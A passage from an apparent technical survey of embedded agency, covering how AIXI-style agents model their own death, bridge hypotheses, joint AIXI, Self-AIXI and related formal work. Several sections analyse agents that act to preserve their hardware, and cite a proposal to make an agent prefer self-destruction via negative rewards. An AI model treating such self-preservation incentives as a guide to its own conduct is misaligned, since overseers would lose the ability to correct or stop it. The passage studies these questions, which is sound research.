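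According to another comment on Bensinger's essay, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice because the agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as you see your own hand when you write. The commenter cautions that this model may leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the agent's action signals, which is the part whose destruction is in question.

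Every agent that learns by trial and error risks making a fatal trial. A parent in the same discussion says that his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if nobody had watched them. Bensinger accepts the comparison and says that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI, starting without a conception of death, eventually arrived at one. The replies make it plausible that a well-taught AIXI would avoid most anvils, but they do not address the assumption that its later choices do not depend on its hardware. Dropping that assumption requires a different agent, such as one with *bridge hypotheses* about which physical events are its own experiences, one that predicts its actions together with its percepts (joint AIXI), or one whose computation the environment carries out.

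### Death as missing probability

A comment on Bensinger's essay points out that standard AIXI already considers histories that stop, because some of the programs on its list of hypotheses get stuck in a loop and never output anything again. Nobody can remove these programs in advance, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will get stuck. The comment corrects Bensinger's discussion, which suggests that someone would have to add endings to the list.

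As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept may not add up to 1. Suppose the robot presses the switch and assigns probability 0.6 to seeing a lit lamp and 0.3 to seeing a dark one. These are the only two percepts it could receive, yet their probabilities add up to 0.9. Beliefs of this kind form a *semimeasure*, which works like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than 1.

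Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the missing 0.1 is the probability of the agent's death. For an environment *ν*, a history *h* and an action *a*, they define the loss as

*L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)*

where the sum covers every percept *e* that might come next. The agent dies at a given step if the environment returns no percept at that step. This is a natural definition if the agent is a policy. A policy assigns an action to each history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never arrives, there is no history to apply the policy to, and the exchange stops. In these terms, "What are the agent's options after death?" has no answer, because the model contains no later step at which to choose.

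The definition can represent any sequence of death risks, such as a 1 per cent chance today and a 50 per cent chance tomorrow if the robot pulls the prop then. It also distinguishes death from sleep. If the beam only cuts the power and somebody restores it an hour later, the agent has not died, because the next percept still arrives, though late by the wall clock.

### The state in which actions do nothing

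Many models represent death as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, which Martin and colleagues call a *death-state*. Once in it, the agent receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. The reward in this percept determines how the agent values dying, while the observation makes no difference.

They then show how to turn any environment of the first kind into one of the second. They add a "death percept" with reward 0 and give it exactly the missing probability. Once it has occurred, it occurs at every later step with probability 1. The probabilities now add up to 1, and the ordinary percepts keep the probabilities they had.

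Their Theorem 5 says that every policy has the same value in the two environments. Suppose each press earns a reward of 1 if the robot survives the step, and the robot has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step. It presses twice. In the first model, we count the reward at each step only if a percept arrives:

*0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.71*

In the second, we average over three complete stories. The robot survives both steps with probability 0.81 and earns 2, survives only the first with probability 0.09 and earns 1, or dies at once with probability 0.1 and earns 0:

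*0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.71*

The general proof works the same way. The second model adds steps to some histories, but each added step has reward 0, so the total doesn't change.

The two models treat actions differently. In the death-state, the policy needs an entry for histories that contain the death percept. Martin and colleagues call this addition "purely technical", since actions taken there have no consequences. "Press" and "wait" therefore remain in the action set, but neither is an effective option.

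| | next percept | actions in the model | effective for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| wire cut | arrives and can vary | press, wait | none |
| arm torn off | arrives and can vary | press, wait | none |
| processor crushed, as missing percept | does not arrive | no further step | none |
| processor crushed, as death-state | always the death percept | press, wait | none |

An agent that cares only about its total reward has no reason to prefer one of the last two rows to the other, so it makes no difference to such an agent whether death leaves it with no options or with options that change nothing. Martin and colleagues built the second environment to match the first, and gave death a reward of 0 for that purpose, so the agreement between the two models is not very surprising, though they take it as a sign that both capture something general about death. Physically, a crushed processor does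 not keep sending useless commands, so the death-state describes a paralysed agent better than a destroyed one.

The fourth accident is harder to place in the table. If the copy in the other room receives percepts that continue the original history, that history has not ended, so by the definition no death has occurred. If we follow only the percepts from the first robot's camera, the agent has died. The definition refers to a stream of percepts but does not specify which physical machine receives them, so the modeller must decide.

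### When subtracting a constant makes the agent prefer death

Theorem 5 implies that subtracting a constant from every reward can change which plan is best if the agent can die. In ordinary decision theory, the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers the value of all plans of the same length by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. But death is modelled as a missing percept, which has no reward to subtract from, so its value stays at 0.

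Suppose the robot has ten steps left and will earn 0.2 per step if it lives, but pulling the prop would kill it at once.

| | live for ten steps | die now | choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| original rewards | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 0 | live |
| 1 subtracted from each reward | 10 × (−0.8) = −8 | 0 | die |
| 1 subtracted, and death-state reward set to −1 | −8 | 10 × (−1) = −10 | live |

The robot's situation is the same in the first two rows, including the lamp, the beam and how the robot ranks its working days. In the third row, the modeller has added an explicit death-state and moved its reward along with the others, and the original preference returns.

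Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, an agent that plans like AIXI but already knows the true environment *μ*. If no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent will not choose an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it will choose such an action whenever it has one. Death is the worst possible outcome for the agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

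They suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could threaten people. Nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour counts as dangerous. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself could also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to do so would be a serious design problem.

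The result also shows that the model's "fear of death" has little to do with options, since the robot assigns no value to being able to choose. It protects its processor when rewards are positive because more steps mean more reward, and it gives up all its future options when rewards are negative because more steps would lower its total reward.

### How survival makes the agent feel safe

AIμ knows its risks, but AIXI has to learn them from experience, and it can't learn from its own death.

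Suppose the robot considers two models of its room equally likely. In the risky model, which is the true one, it has a 0.1 chance of dying at every step. The safe model predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the robot survives a step, the safe model gave this probability 1 and the risky model gave it 0.9. Each survived step therefore multiplies the odds on the risky model by 0.9. After *n* steps, its probability is

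*0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)*

| steps survived | probability of the risky model | estimated risk at the next step | true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

The more danger the robot survives, the safer it believes it is. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent's belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe version, and that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes goes to zero. Few agents would last that long in this room, since at a 10 per cent risk per step only about one robot in 38,000 would survive a hundred steps.

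The robot has applied Bayes's rule correctly. If a thousand such robots start in safe rooms and a thousand in risky ones, all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still running after twenty steps. A survivor chosen at random has a 122 in 1,122 chance, or 11 per cent, of being in a risky room. But the 122 survivors in risky rooms all believe they are probably in a safe one, and no robot remains to believe the opposite. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence reaches only those in a position to observe it.

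In the calculation above, the two models differ only in their predictions about the robot's own death. The robot can do better if other evidence distinguishes the rooms. Cracks in the beam or the remains of earlier robots would be more likely in a risky room, so seeing them would count against the safe model.

### Deadly actions the agent has never tried

AIXI can grow confident that it will survive and still believe that some actions could kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions. One is always safe, and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. If the agent never jumps because it believes that jumping may be fatal, it learns nothing about what jumping would do.

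Suppose the robot again gives equal weight to two models, but they now differ only on whether pulling the prop kills it or is harmless. If the robot presses the switch twenty times and leaves the prop alone, each model stays at 50 per cent, because both gave every step the same probability. In the earlier case, twenty steps brought the risky model down to 11 per cent because each step was risky under that model. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal".

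This is one instance of a wider limit. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take. For a similar reason, the robot at the fork in the previous section never discovered that the right-hand path was harmless. When an action is deadly, the limit protects an agent that already fears it. A robot that starts out afraid of pulling the prop never collects the evidence that might remove its fear. The limit doesn't protect a robot that starts out unafraid, which is why the anvil problem depends so heavily on what the agent believes before its first dangerous choice.

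### Missing probability as ignorance

Everything since Theorem 5 assumes that the missing probability represents death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question this assumption in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. One can interpret such a program literally, as a world that stops sending percepts, or as a forecaster that stops making predictions even though the world may continue.

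On the second reading, the robot's beliefs about the lamp are incomplete. It has assigned 0.6 to "lit" and 0.3 to "dark", but has not determined how to divide the other 0.1 between them. Its beliefs therefore correspond to a *credal set*, the set of probability distributions in which "lit" has a probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and "dark" has the rest.

To choose an action, the agent has to turn this set into a single value. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. For these semimeasures, the integral equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. In effect, the agent assumes that the missing probability falls on the worst case.

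With a reward of 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one, both readings give a value of 0.6. If the missing 0.1 means death, it adds nothing to the value. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a dark lamp, which also adds nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings give every policy the same value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one is 0. The standard theory usually meets these conditions, which may be one reason the difference attracted little attention.

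Now subtract 1 from both rewards, so that a lit lamp is worth 0 and a dark one −1:

*death: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.3*

*ignorance: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4*

The value under ignorance has fallen by 1, from 0.6 to −0.4. The value under death has fallen by only 0.9, because the subtraction did not affect the missing tenth. So the reversal that Martin and colleagues found does not arise on the ignorance reading. When the robot's model makes no prediction about what follows from pulling the prop, the worst case moves down with the rest of the scale. In the ten-step example, living would be worth −8 and the worst case −10, so the robot would leave the prop alone.

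In other cases, the ignorance reading can make an agent reckless. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first always earns 1. The second has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time, and earns 2 if the interaction continues. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the first action is worth 1. If an ending is death, always taking the second is worth only 2/3, so the cautious policy is better.

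If an ending is only a gap in the agent's predictions, the worst case after it is a reward of 1 per step, because the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the second policy is then worth more than 2/3, and the calculation gives 4/3. The agent now prefers the second action because it expects to earn 2 while its predictions hold and at least 1 afterwards, which is never less than the cautious policy earns.

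Which agent is right depends on whether the interaction ends or only the forecast does, and the probabilities don't settle this. The second agent has given up its future for a few extra points if the interaction ends, while the first has given up reward needlessly if it continues. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability usually coincides with a chance of death. They are equally cautious about their own proposal, because not knowing what will happen is not by itself a reason to expect the worst. An agent could instead ignore the silent programs and rescale the remaining predictions to add up to 1. The robot would then give "lit" a probability of two thirds and no longer account for the missing tenth in its planning.

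They are mainly interested in agents that pursue goals other than reward, and the choice of reading affects what such agents can care about. On the death reading, a designer has to say how good each finite history is, including those that end with the agent's destruction. An agent could therefore care about the lamp after its own death. It could rate "set the timer, then died" above "did not set the timer, then died", although it will receive no percept of the lamp in either case. A reward-maximising robot would not have this reason to set the timer, because rewards stop when percepts do. The ignorance reading has the mathematical advantage that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the agent's values from below. This is not generally possible on the death reading when some rewards are negative.

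The two readings also differ on whether the robot keeps its options. If the missing probability is death, a robot that plans to pull the prop expects to have no next choice in that share of cases. If it is ignorance, the robot expects to keep choosing between "press" and "wait" but cannot predict what either will do. The second reading suits a robot whose camera has failed or that has entered a room unlike any it has seen. It does not suit a robot whose processor the beam has crushed, because that robot will send no more commands and so has no effects left to predict.

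## How an agent can find itself in its own model of the world

A robot could predict exactly how a beam will fall and still fail to foresee its own destruction. Its model of the room might include a grey box on the floor and predict that the beam will flatten it at five o'clock, but the robot has a reason to move only if it also knows that the box is its processor. AIXI cannot represent this fact because its hypotheses describe an environment that receives actions from outside, and so leave out whatever produces those actions.

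### Naturalised induction

*Naturalised induction* is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. Demski and Garrabrant credit Caspar Oesterheld with observing that it involves a mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". The robot's evidence consists of percepts and decisions, while its model of the room consists of boxes, beams and wires. Nothing in the evidence or the model shows which percepts and decisions correspond to which physical objects.

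Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks how we could test whether an agent is good at this. For ordinary prediction, Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s supplies a test. On each turn the environment outputs one bit, and the agent has to give the probability that the bit will be 1. Three choices complete the test:

- The possible environments are all the Turing machines that write out bits one after another.
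- The agent's score on one environment is the sum, over all turns, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came.
- Simple environments count for more, as in AIXI: a machine *M* that takes *ℓ(M)* bits to specify has weight 2^(−*ℓ(M)*).

If *S(A, M)* is the score of agent *A* on machine *M*, the total is

*Σ 2^(−ℓ(M)) · S(A, M)*, summed over every machine *M*.

The environment in this test can affect the agent only by sending it bits. If the machine stops writing, scoring ends with the last bit it wrote. An agent that predicted this would get no credit and could not express the prediction, since it can give only the probability that the next bit is a 1.

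Soares finds that none of the three choices carries over to an agent inside its environment. Almost no Turing machines contain the agent, and it would be strange to test an agent on worlds where it could not exist. Restricting the test to machines that "embed" the agent would require a definition of embedding. Scoring is also harder, because the agent can change what it is trying to predict. A robot that smashed the lamp could then predict darkness perfectly, and it isn't obvious whether this should count as success. A preference for simplicity is also difficult to define over "possible realities", especially if future physics may surprise us. Soares leaves all three questions open.

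In his Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. If the agent gives off too much heat, a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of the prizes. In Hutter's older framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot respond to the heat produced in computing them. In the game, two agents might both output "crack the box", one after finding a shortcut and the other after an hour of calculation, and only the second would lose the prizes.

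A reader of *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), the forum post that announced the paper, asks whether heat sensors on the agent's hardware could solve this by turning facts about its embedding into observations. With sensors, the robot could learn that the temperature rises whenever a box of this kind is in front of it. But to discover that it could stay cool by thinking less, it would have to connect the temperature with its own thinking, and the framework has no variable for its thinking.

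### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, argues that an agent needs *bridge hypotheses*, which link the physical states in its model to its own experiences and decisions. The agent assigns probabilities to these hypotheses and revises them as it gets evidence, just as it does with its beliefs about physics.

His example is Cai, an imaginary agent that sees rows of four coloured patches and tries to predict the next row. Each patch is cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai supposes that the world is a grid of nine tiles, each of them white, black or grey, and that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle. The four patches would then show the four neighbouring tiles. Two theories fit everything Cai has seen:

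| | how tiles look to Cai | how tiles change |
|---|---|---|
| theory A | black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | several laws, with exceptions |
| theory B | the same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

Theory A has the simpler bridge, and theory B has the simpler physics. They predict different colours in future, so Cai's expectations depend on how it weighs the two kinds of simplicity. Bensinger warns against going too far in either direction. An agent that allows sufficiently complicated bridges could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom separately linked to some complex experience. An agent that insists on very simple bridges will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

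Bridges can also link an agent to its hardware. People had to discover their link to the brain, which Aristotle thought was an organ for cooling the blood. We learned otherwise by opening the heads of people who resembled us and inferring that we had the same organ. A robot could examine its transistors under a microscope, but it would still have to work out whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its memory.

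Our robot needs different bridges to foresee different kinds of damage:

| bridge | what it helps the robot foresee |
|---|---|
| charges in the camera correspond to percepts | if the camera breaks, its percepts will no longer show the lamp |
| current in the motor cable corresponds to the command "press" | if the arm comes off, the command will move nothing |
| activity in the processor corresponds to deliberation | if the beam crushes the processor, there will be no more commands |

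To foresee the effect of cutting the lamp wire, ordinary beliefs about lamps are enough.

AIXI can form the bridges in the first two rows of the table without forming the one in the third. The shortest program that predicts its percepts may well simulate the whole room and then read off the signal from one camera, and the part of the program that finds the camera is a bridge. AIXI feeds its actions into that program from outside, so the program has to specify where the actions enter the room but not what produces them.

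Designers could build in fixed bridges instead of leaving the agent to find them. Bensinger objects that the designers are not certain which bridges are right, and that the hardware may change. If engineers moved the robot's program from its left-hand processor to its right-hand one, a robot with a fixed bridge would keep shielding the left-hand processor from falling beams.

A follow-up post, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". If we draw a permanent line between them and physical hypotheses, we may penalise complexity too heavily on one side, and a scheme that suits one brain may fail when the brain expands onto new hardware. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that babies learn this way. These are good reasons not to give every agent a separate list of bridges, but an agent still needs the information in the third row of the table, in some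 form, to foresee its own destruction.

In the fourth accident, that information is ambiguous because "I am the processor running this program" fits both the robot's processor and the copy in the next room. The robot can tell which one it is if their cameras show different rooms, but if the two have received identical percepts, it cannot tell from its evidence whether the beam is above its own processor or the other one. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory about which programs the universe is running, starts from the program instead of from a particular processor.

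### How much of itself an agent can model

A complete picture of a robot, stored in the robot's memory, would have to show the memory, including the picture, and so on without end. A similar problem arises with time. Soares imagines a predictor that, like AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length that take at most *t* steps per turn. If the predictor runs a thousand programs for up to a thousand steps each, it may need a million steps per turn, and so will any world that contains it. Every program it considers stops within a thousand steps, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence.

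These arguments still allow some complete self-descriptions. "Start at 1 and keep adding 1" describes infinitely many numbers in a few words. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, a forum post, applies the same idea to a machine that models itself. A few equations specify how the machine's memory, internal state and output change at each step. The machine stores these equations and a description of its own starting state. It fits that description inside itself by quining, a technique for writing programs that can reproduce their own text. It then calculates only the parts of the model it needs.

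An agent may have to act before it can finish a calculation. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Researchers call its doubt about these consequences *logical uncertainty*. A robot could therefore have a perfect description of its own processor and a falling beam, and be crushed before it had worked out where the beam would land.

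Some questions an agent can ask about itself have no stable answer, however much time it has. The forum post considers a machine that must predict its own first answer, 0 or 1, and then give whichever answer it has predicted is less likely. An ordinary calculation may never finish, and then there is no first answer to predict. The machine could instead choose 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, which would make a prediction of one half correct.

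A warning about a falling beam can have the same structure. If the robot predicts that the beam will crush it, it will move, and the prediction will be false. The robot can avoid this by predicting the result of each action separately. The beam will crush it if it stays and miss it if it moves. The robot can make both predictions without knowing what it will do.

The robot needs only a small self-model for this. It can represent its processor as a box in a particular place that stops sending commands if the load on it exceeds some limit. People don't need to know the state of a single neuron to know that a falling piano would kill them. Other dangers require more detail. To avoid the magnet that would erase its record of switch 417, the robot has to know where it stores that record. To do well in the Heating Up game, it has to estimate how long its calculation will take.

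A self-model can also be too simple to be useful, as Cai's is. Theory A includes a law that turns certain black tiles white, and Cai believes it is a black tile. But one tile could not carry out all of Cai's reasoning. Bensinger concludes that either the reasoning happens somewhere outside the grid or the world is much more complex than Cai thinks. So even if Cai predicted its tile would turn white, it could not tell whether it would still be thinking afterwards.

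### Agent and world as Turing machines

A proposal on the Alignment Forum defines what it means for a world to embed an agent by representing both as Turing machines. Let *A* be the agent and *M* its model of the world. Each machine has a tape of cells containing 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, whether the head moves left, right or not at all, and which state comes next. We can draw each machine as a diagram with a dot for each state and a labelled arrow for each possible step. *A* is embedded in *M* if the diagram of *A* occurs, in some suitable sense, within the diagram of *M*.

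A good definition should meet three requirements:

- The agent may stop running, for example because an anvil lands on it.
- The agent runs alongside the rest of the world, which does not pause while it thinks.
- Something can interrupt the agent in the middle of a computation.

The strictest definition is a *simulation embedding*. This is a relation that pairs states of *A* with states of *M* so that:

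1. every initial state of *A* has a partner in *M*;
2. if *p* and *q* are partners and *A* has an arrow from *p* to *p′*, then *M* has an arrow with the same label from *q* to some state *q′*, and *p′* and *q′* are partners.

In effect, *M* contains a replica of *A* and calls it as a program calls a subroutine. The definition does not restrict what *M* does before or after the call, so *M* may run the agent once and never again, which meets the first requirement. But during a call, every step of *M* has to be a step of *A*, so the rest of the world cannot change while the agent computes, and nothing can interrupt the computation. The beam could fall on the robot only between two of its computations.

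A *weak simulation embedding* relaxes the second condition. After *M* takes the matching step from *q* to *q′*, it may take any number of other steps before it reaches a partner of *p′*. The beam can move during those steps, so the agent runs alongside the world. The definition also requires only that some path lead to the partner of *p′*, so there may be other paths on which the beam lands and the agent's computation never resumes.

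| | may stop running | runs alongside the world | can be interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent outside the world, as in AIXI | no | no | no |
| simulation embedding | yes | no | no |
| weak simulation embedding | yes | yes | yes |

The weak definition is too easy to satisfy. When a machine reads a 0, it can write 0 or 1 and move in one of three ways, which makes six possibilities. Reading a 1 gives another six, so a state can behave in only 6 × 6 = 36 ways, ignoring which state comes next. Take a machine *M* with 36 states, one of each kind, arranged in a circle so that every step leads to the next state. We can pair each state of any agent *A* with the state of *M* that behaves in the same way, and pair any halting state with any state of *M*. After each matching step, *M* eventually reaches the state paired with *A*'s next state. It therefore satisfies the weak definition for every agent,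 although it keeps no record of any agent's state and does not run any of them. A better definition would require *M* to preserve the agent's state and memory during the extra steps, as a computer does when it switches between programs.

Both definitions also depend on how the agent's program is written. If we rewrote the program in a different style, its diagram would change and the embedding might disappear, even though the agent would give the same output for every input. The natural remedy is to define embedding *up to equivalence*, so that the model counts as containing *A* if it contains some machine *A′* that computes the same function.

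No algorithm can decide in every case whether a model contains such a machine, because none can decide in every case whether two machines compute the same function. For any program *H*, let *A* be a machine that outputs 0 for every number *n*, and let *A′* be a machine that runs *H* for *n* steps, then outputs 1 if *H* has halted and 0 otherwise. Both machines always finish, and they compute the same function exactly when *H* never halts. We could therefore use a general test for equivalence to decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

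This result rules out a method that works for every pair of machines, but the robot may need to recognise only a few. It can identify an exact copy by comparing the two programs line by line. If someone has rewritten its program in another language, it may still be able to prove that the translation is faithful. But if another machine has matched it in every test so far, the robot may never be able to establish whether the two are equivalent.

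### An agent that predicts its own actions

Another way to put the agent into its model is to have it predict its own actions the way it predicts its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, studies a variant of AIXI called *joint AIXI*, whose hypotheses generate the entire history of actions and percepts, *a₁e₁a₂e₂…*. Joint AIXI calculates the probability of a percept given an action with the conditional-probability formula from the five-and-ten problem.

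This makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. When joint AIXI considers an action *a* after a history *h*, each hypothesis *ν* gains or loses weight according to how probable it made that action. If *P(h, a)* is the probability that the hypotheses together give to *h* followed by *a*, then

*weight of ν given h and a = prior weight of ν × ν(h, a) / P(h, a)*

Suppose the robot begins with two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the wire is whole and the robot presses the switch with probability 0.9. In the other, someone has cut the wire and the robot presses with probability 0.1. Standard AIXI would give pressing a 50 per cent chance of lighting the lamp. Joint AIXI first updates on the fact that it presses, which raises the probability of a whole wire to

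*0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9*

Pressing now seems to have a 90 per cent chance of success, although it does not mend the wire. Joint AIXI follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action would cause. The robot at the fork used evidential reasoning when it went left because going right would have been a sign of damage.

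Joint AIXI can represent its own end. Some of its hypotheses stop before the next action, and others predict that after the beam falls every action will be "wait", whatever the lamp is doing. In the latter, an event in the room changes the robot's policy. But the agent still plans like AIXI, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step, and this undermines what it has learned about how it will act.

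Suppose the robot thinks a falling beam is equally likely to crush its processor or do no harm. It considers pulling the prop and then pressing the switch. To evaluate the press, it assumes that the press occurs. A crushed processor would not have sent the command, so the robot rules out its destruction and concludes that pressing the switch after the fall is certain to light the lamp. By this calculation, pulling the prop does not reduce its chance of lighting the lamp. The robot can represent its own destruction, but it ignores that possibility whenever it plans what to do afterwards.

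Joint AIXI may also have trouble learning, even in a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's actions, so the agent receives a reward of 1 if it sends a 1 and 0 if it sends a 0. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the resulting percepts falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

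An agent that had learned the rule would give each percept a probability very close to 1, and the product of these probabilities would stay above some fixed positive number. If the probabilities stay further below 1, the product can fall towards zero. At 0.9 per percept, it is about 0.005 after fifty steps. Standard AIXI does not have this problem, because "repeat the action" is one of its short programs and keeps a fixed share of the weight, however the actions were chosen. Joint AIXI's hypotheses have to account for the actions too. If the actions follow no computable pattern, the whole sequence of actions and percepts may have no simple explanation, even though the percepts are easy to predict from the actions.

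The theorem concerns only the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and no computable sequence of actions has the property it requires. Wyeth and Hutter consider this case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they could not assume that its own actions would fit one of them. But an agent in use would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

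Wyeth and Hutter also show that a small change removes the problem for deterministic environments. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that those for the next symbol always add up to 1, it learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment on its list, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether this works for environments that involve chance is an open question, and they think it unlikely. The change also has a drawback for an agent that might break, because it removes the missing probability that let the model represent a history that ends. A rescaled agent can still represent its destruction as an endless run of "wait", but not as the end of its history.

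### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

Joint AIXI's own actions may not fit any of its hypotheses. An agent has a *grain of truth* if the true world is among its hypotheses, which is difficult to arrange when the world contains other agents like it. If two robots try to predict each other by running each other's programs, each has to simulate a simulation of itself, so neither finishes.

*Reflective oracles* offer a solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Ordinarily, it cannot answer such questions about machines that consult it, because a machine could ask whether it will output a 1 and then do the opposite, making any definite answer false. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases. Researchers at MIRI used one to construct *reflective AIXI*, an agent whose list of possible environments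 includes some that contain other agents of the same kind.

Reflective AIXI can therefore model a robot like itself in the next room, including what happens to that robot when a beam falls. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach to embeddedness. They point out that a program can approximate it with estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, a stronger result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But it still has unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how it would treat changes that improve its own reasoning.

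*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies the agents from this line of work as *decoupled*, because their environments may contain other agents but not the agent itself. The oracle can also assign probabilities to the agent's own actions. The obstacle is in the planning, because an agent that plans by choosing the best action at every later step does not use the prediction that it will be unable to choose.

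*Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses predictions of its own behavior when it plans. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it plans only its next action. For each action available now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as it expects to. Suppose the robot expects that after the beam falls, it would press the switch only one time in ten. It would value the option of pressing the switch after the fall at a tenth of what AIXI would, so it has a reason to leave the prop alone.

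However, according to Wyeth and Hutter, Self-AIXI assumes that the policy and the environment are independent. In its model, a beam cannot change the policy, so the robot can represent damage only as a habit it always had, such as "stop pressing once a beam has fallen". The assumption also means that only the robot's own actions count as evidence about its policy, so watching a beam crush an identical robot would not make it any more likely to expect the same for itself. It could learn from a weak magnet that made its own choices worse, but not from a beam that crushed its processor, because it would not survive to learn.

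### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the assumption that the agent is independent of its surroundings. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, which describes the agent, how it learns, its surroundings and any other agents together. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Evidence about its surroundings can therefore change its beliefs about itself, and its own actions can be evidence about other agents.

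The framework gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe has a shorter description if its agents resemble one another. If two robots run the same program, for example, the description needs to include that program only once. The agent therefore tends to expect similar agents to behave similarly in similar situations. It cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

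The same preference for short descriptions helps the robot predict damage to itself. A universe in which falling beams crush every processor is simpler than one in which they crush every processor except the robot's. On seeing a beam destroy an identical machine, AIXI would register just another percept, but the robot has a reason to expect that a beam would destroy its own processor too.

The agent also needs a grain of truth, which here means that its hypotheses must include the universe containing it. The framework meets this requirement with a *Reflective Universal Inductor*, an alternative to the reflective oracle that can make consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor. As in Martin and colleagues' account of death, probabilities may add up to less than 1 to allow for histories that end. A history can end before the agent's next action, so this agent can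 represent an end to its actions as well as to its percepts.

| | can represent its own actions ceasing | can represent events altering its own policy | how it treats its later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no, only its percepts | no | assumes the best choice |
| joint AIXI | yes | yes | assumes the best choice |
| reflective AIXI | for similar agents in its environment | for similar agents in its environment | assumes the best choice |
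| Self-AIXI | yes, as part of a policy that falls silent | no | predicts them |
| embedded universal predictive intelligence | yes | yes | depends on how it plans |

The last entry matters because *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lets an agent use its predictions in more than one way. If the robot plans by assuming it will choose the best action at every later step, it again ignores the chance that it will be unable to choose. If it plans with the actions it expects to take, a prediction that it will fall silent lowers the value of pulling the prop.

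The framework guarantees that an agent with a grain of truth will learn to accurately predict the events that actually occur. But like AIXI, the agent may never learn what a fatal action it avoids would do. The robot has to infer this from what it has seen happen to other machines and from recognising that its own processor is the same kind of machine.

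## Agents whose computation is carried out by their environment

An agent can predict its own actions even if something outside the world computes them, as in most variants of AIXI. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved the agent into its environment one part at a time, until the environment did all the computing. Their final model contains no step at which the agent chooses an action, so it is not obvious whether the agent still has options.

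### Code that the environment can change

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring began with an agent much like AIXI that can rewrite its own program. The environment can read this program but not alter it. The agent is already mortal in one sense, because it might turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the program too.

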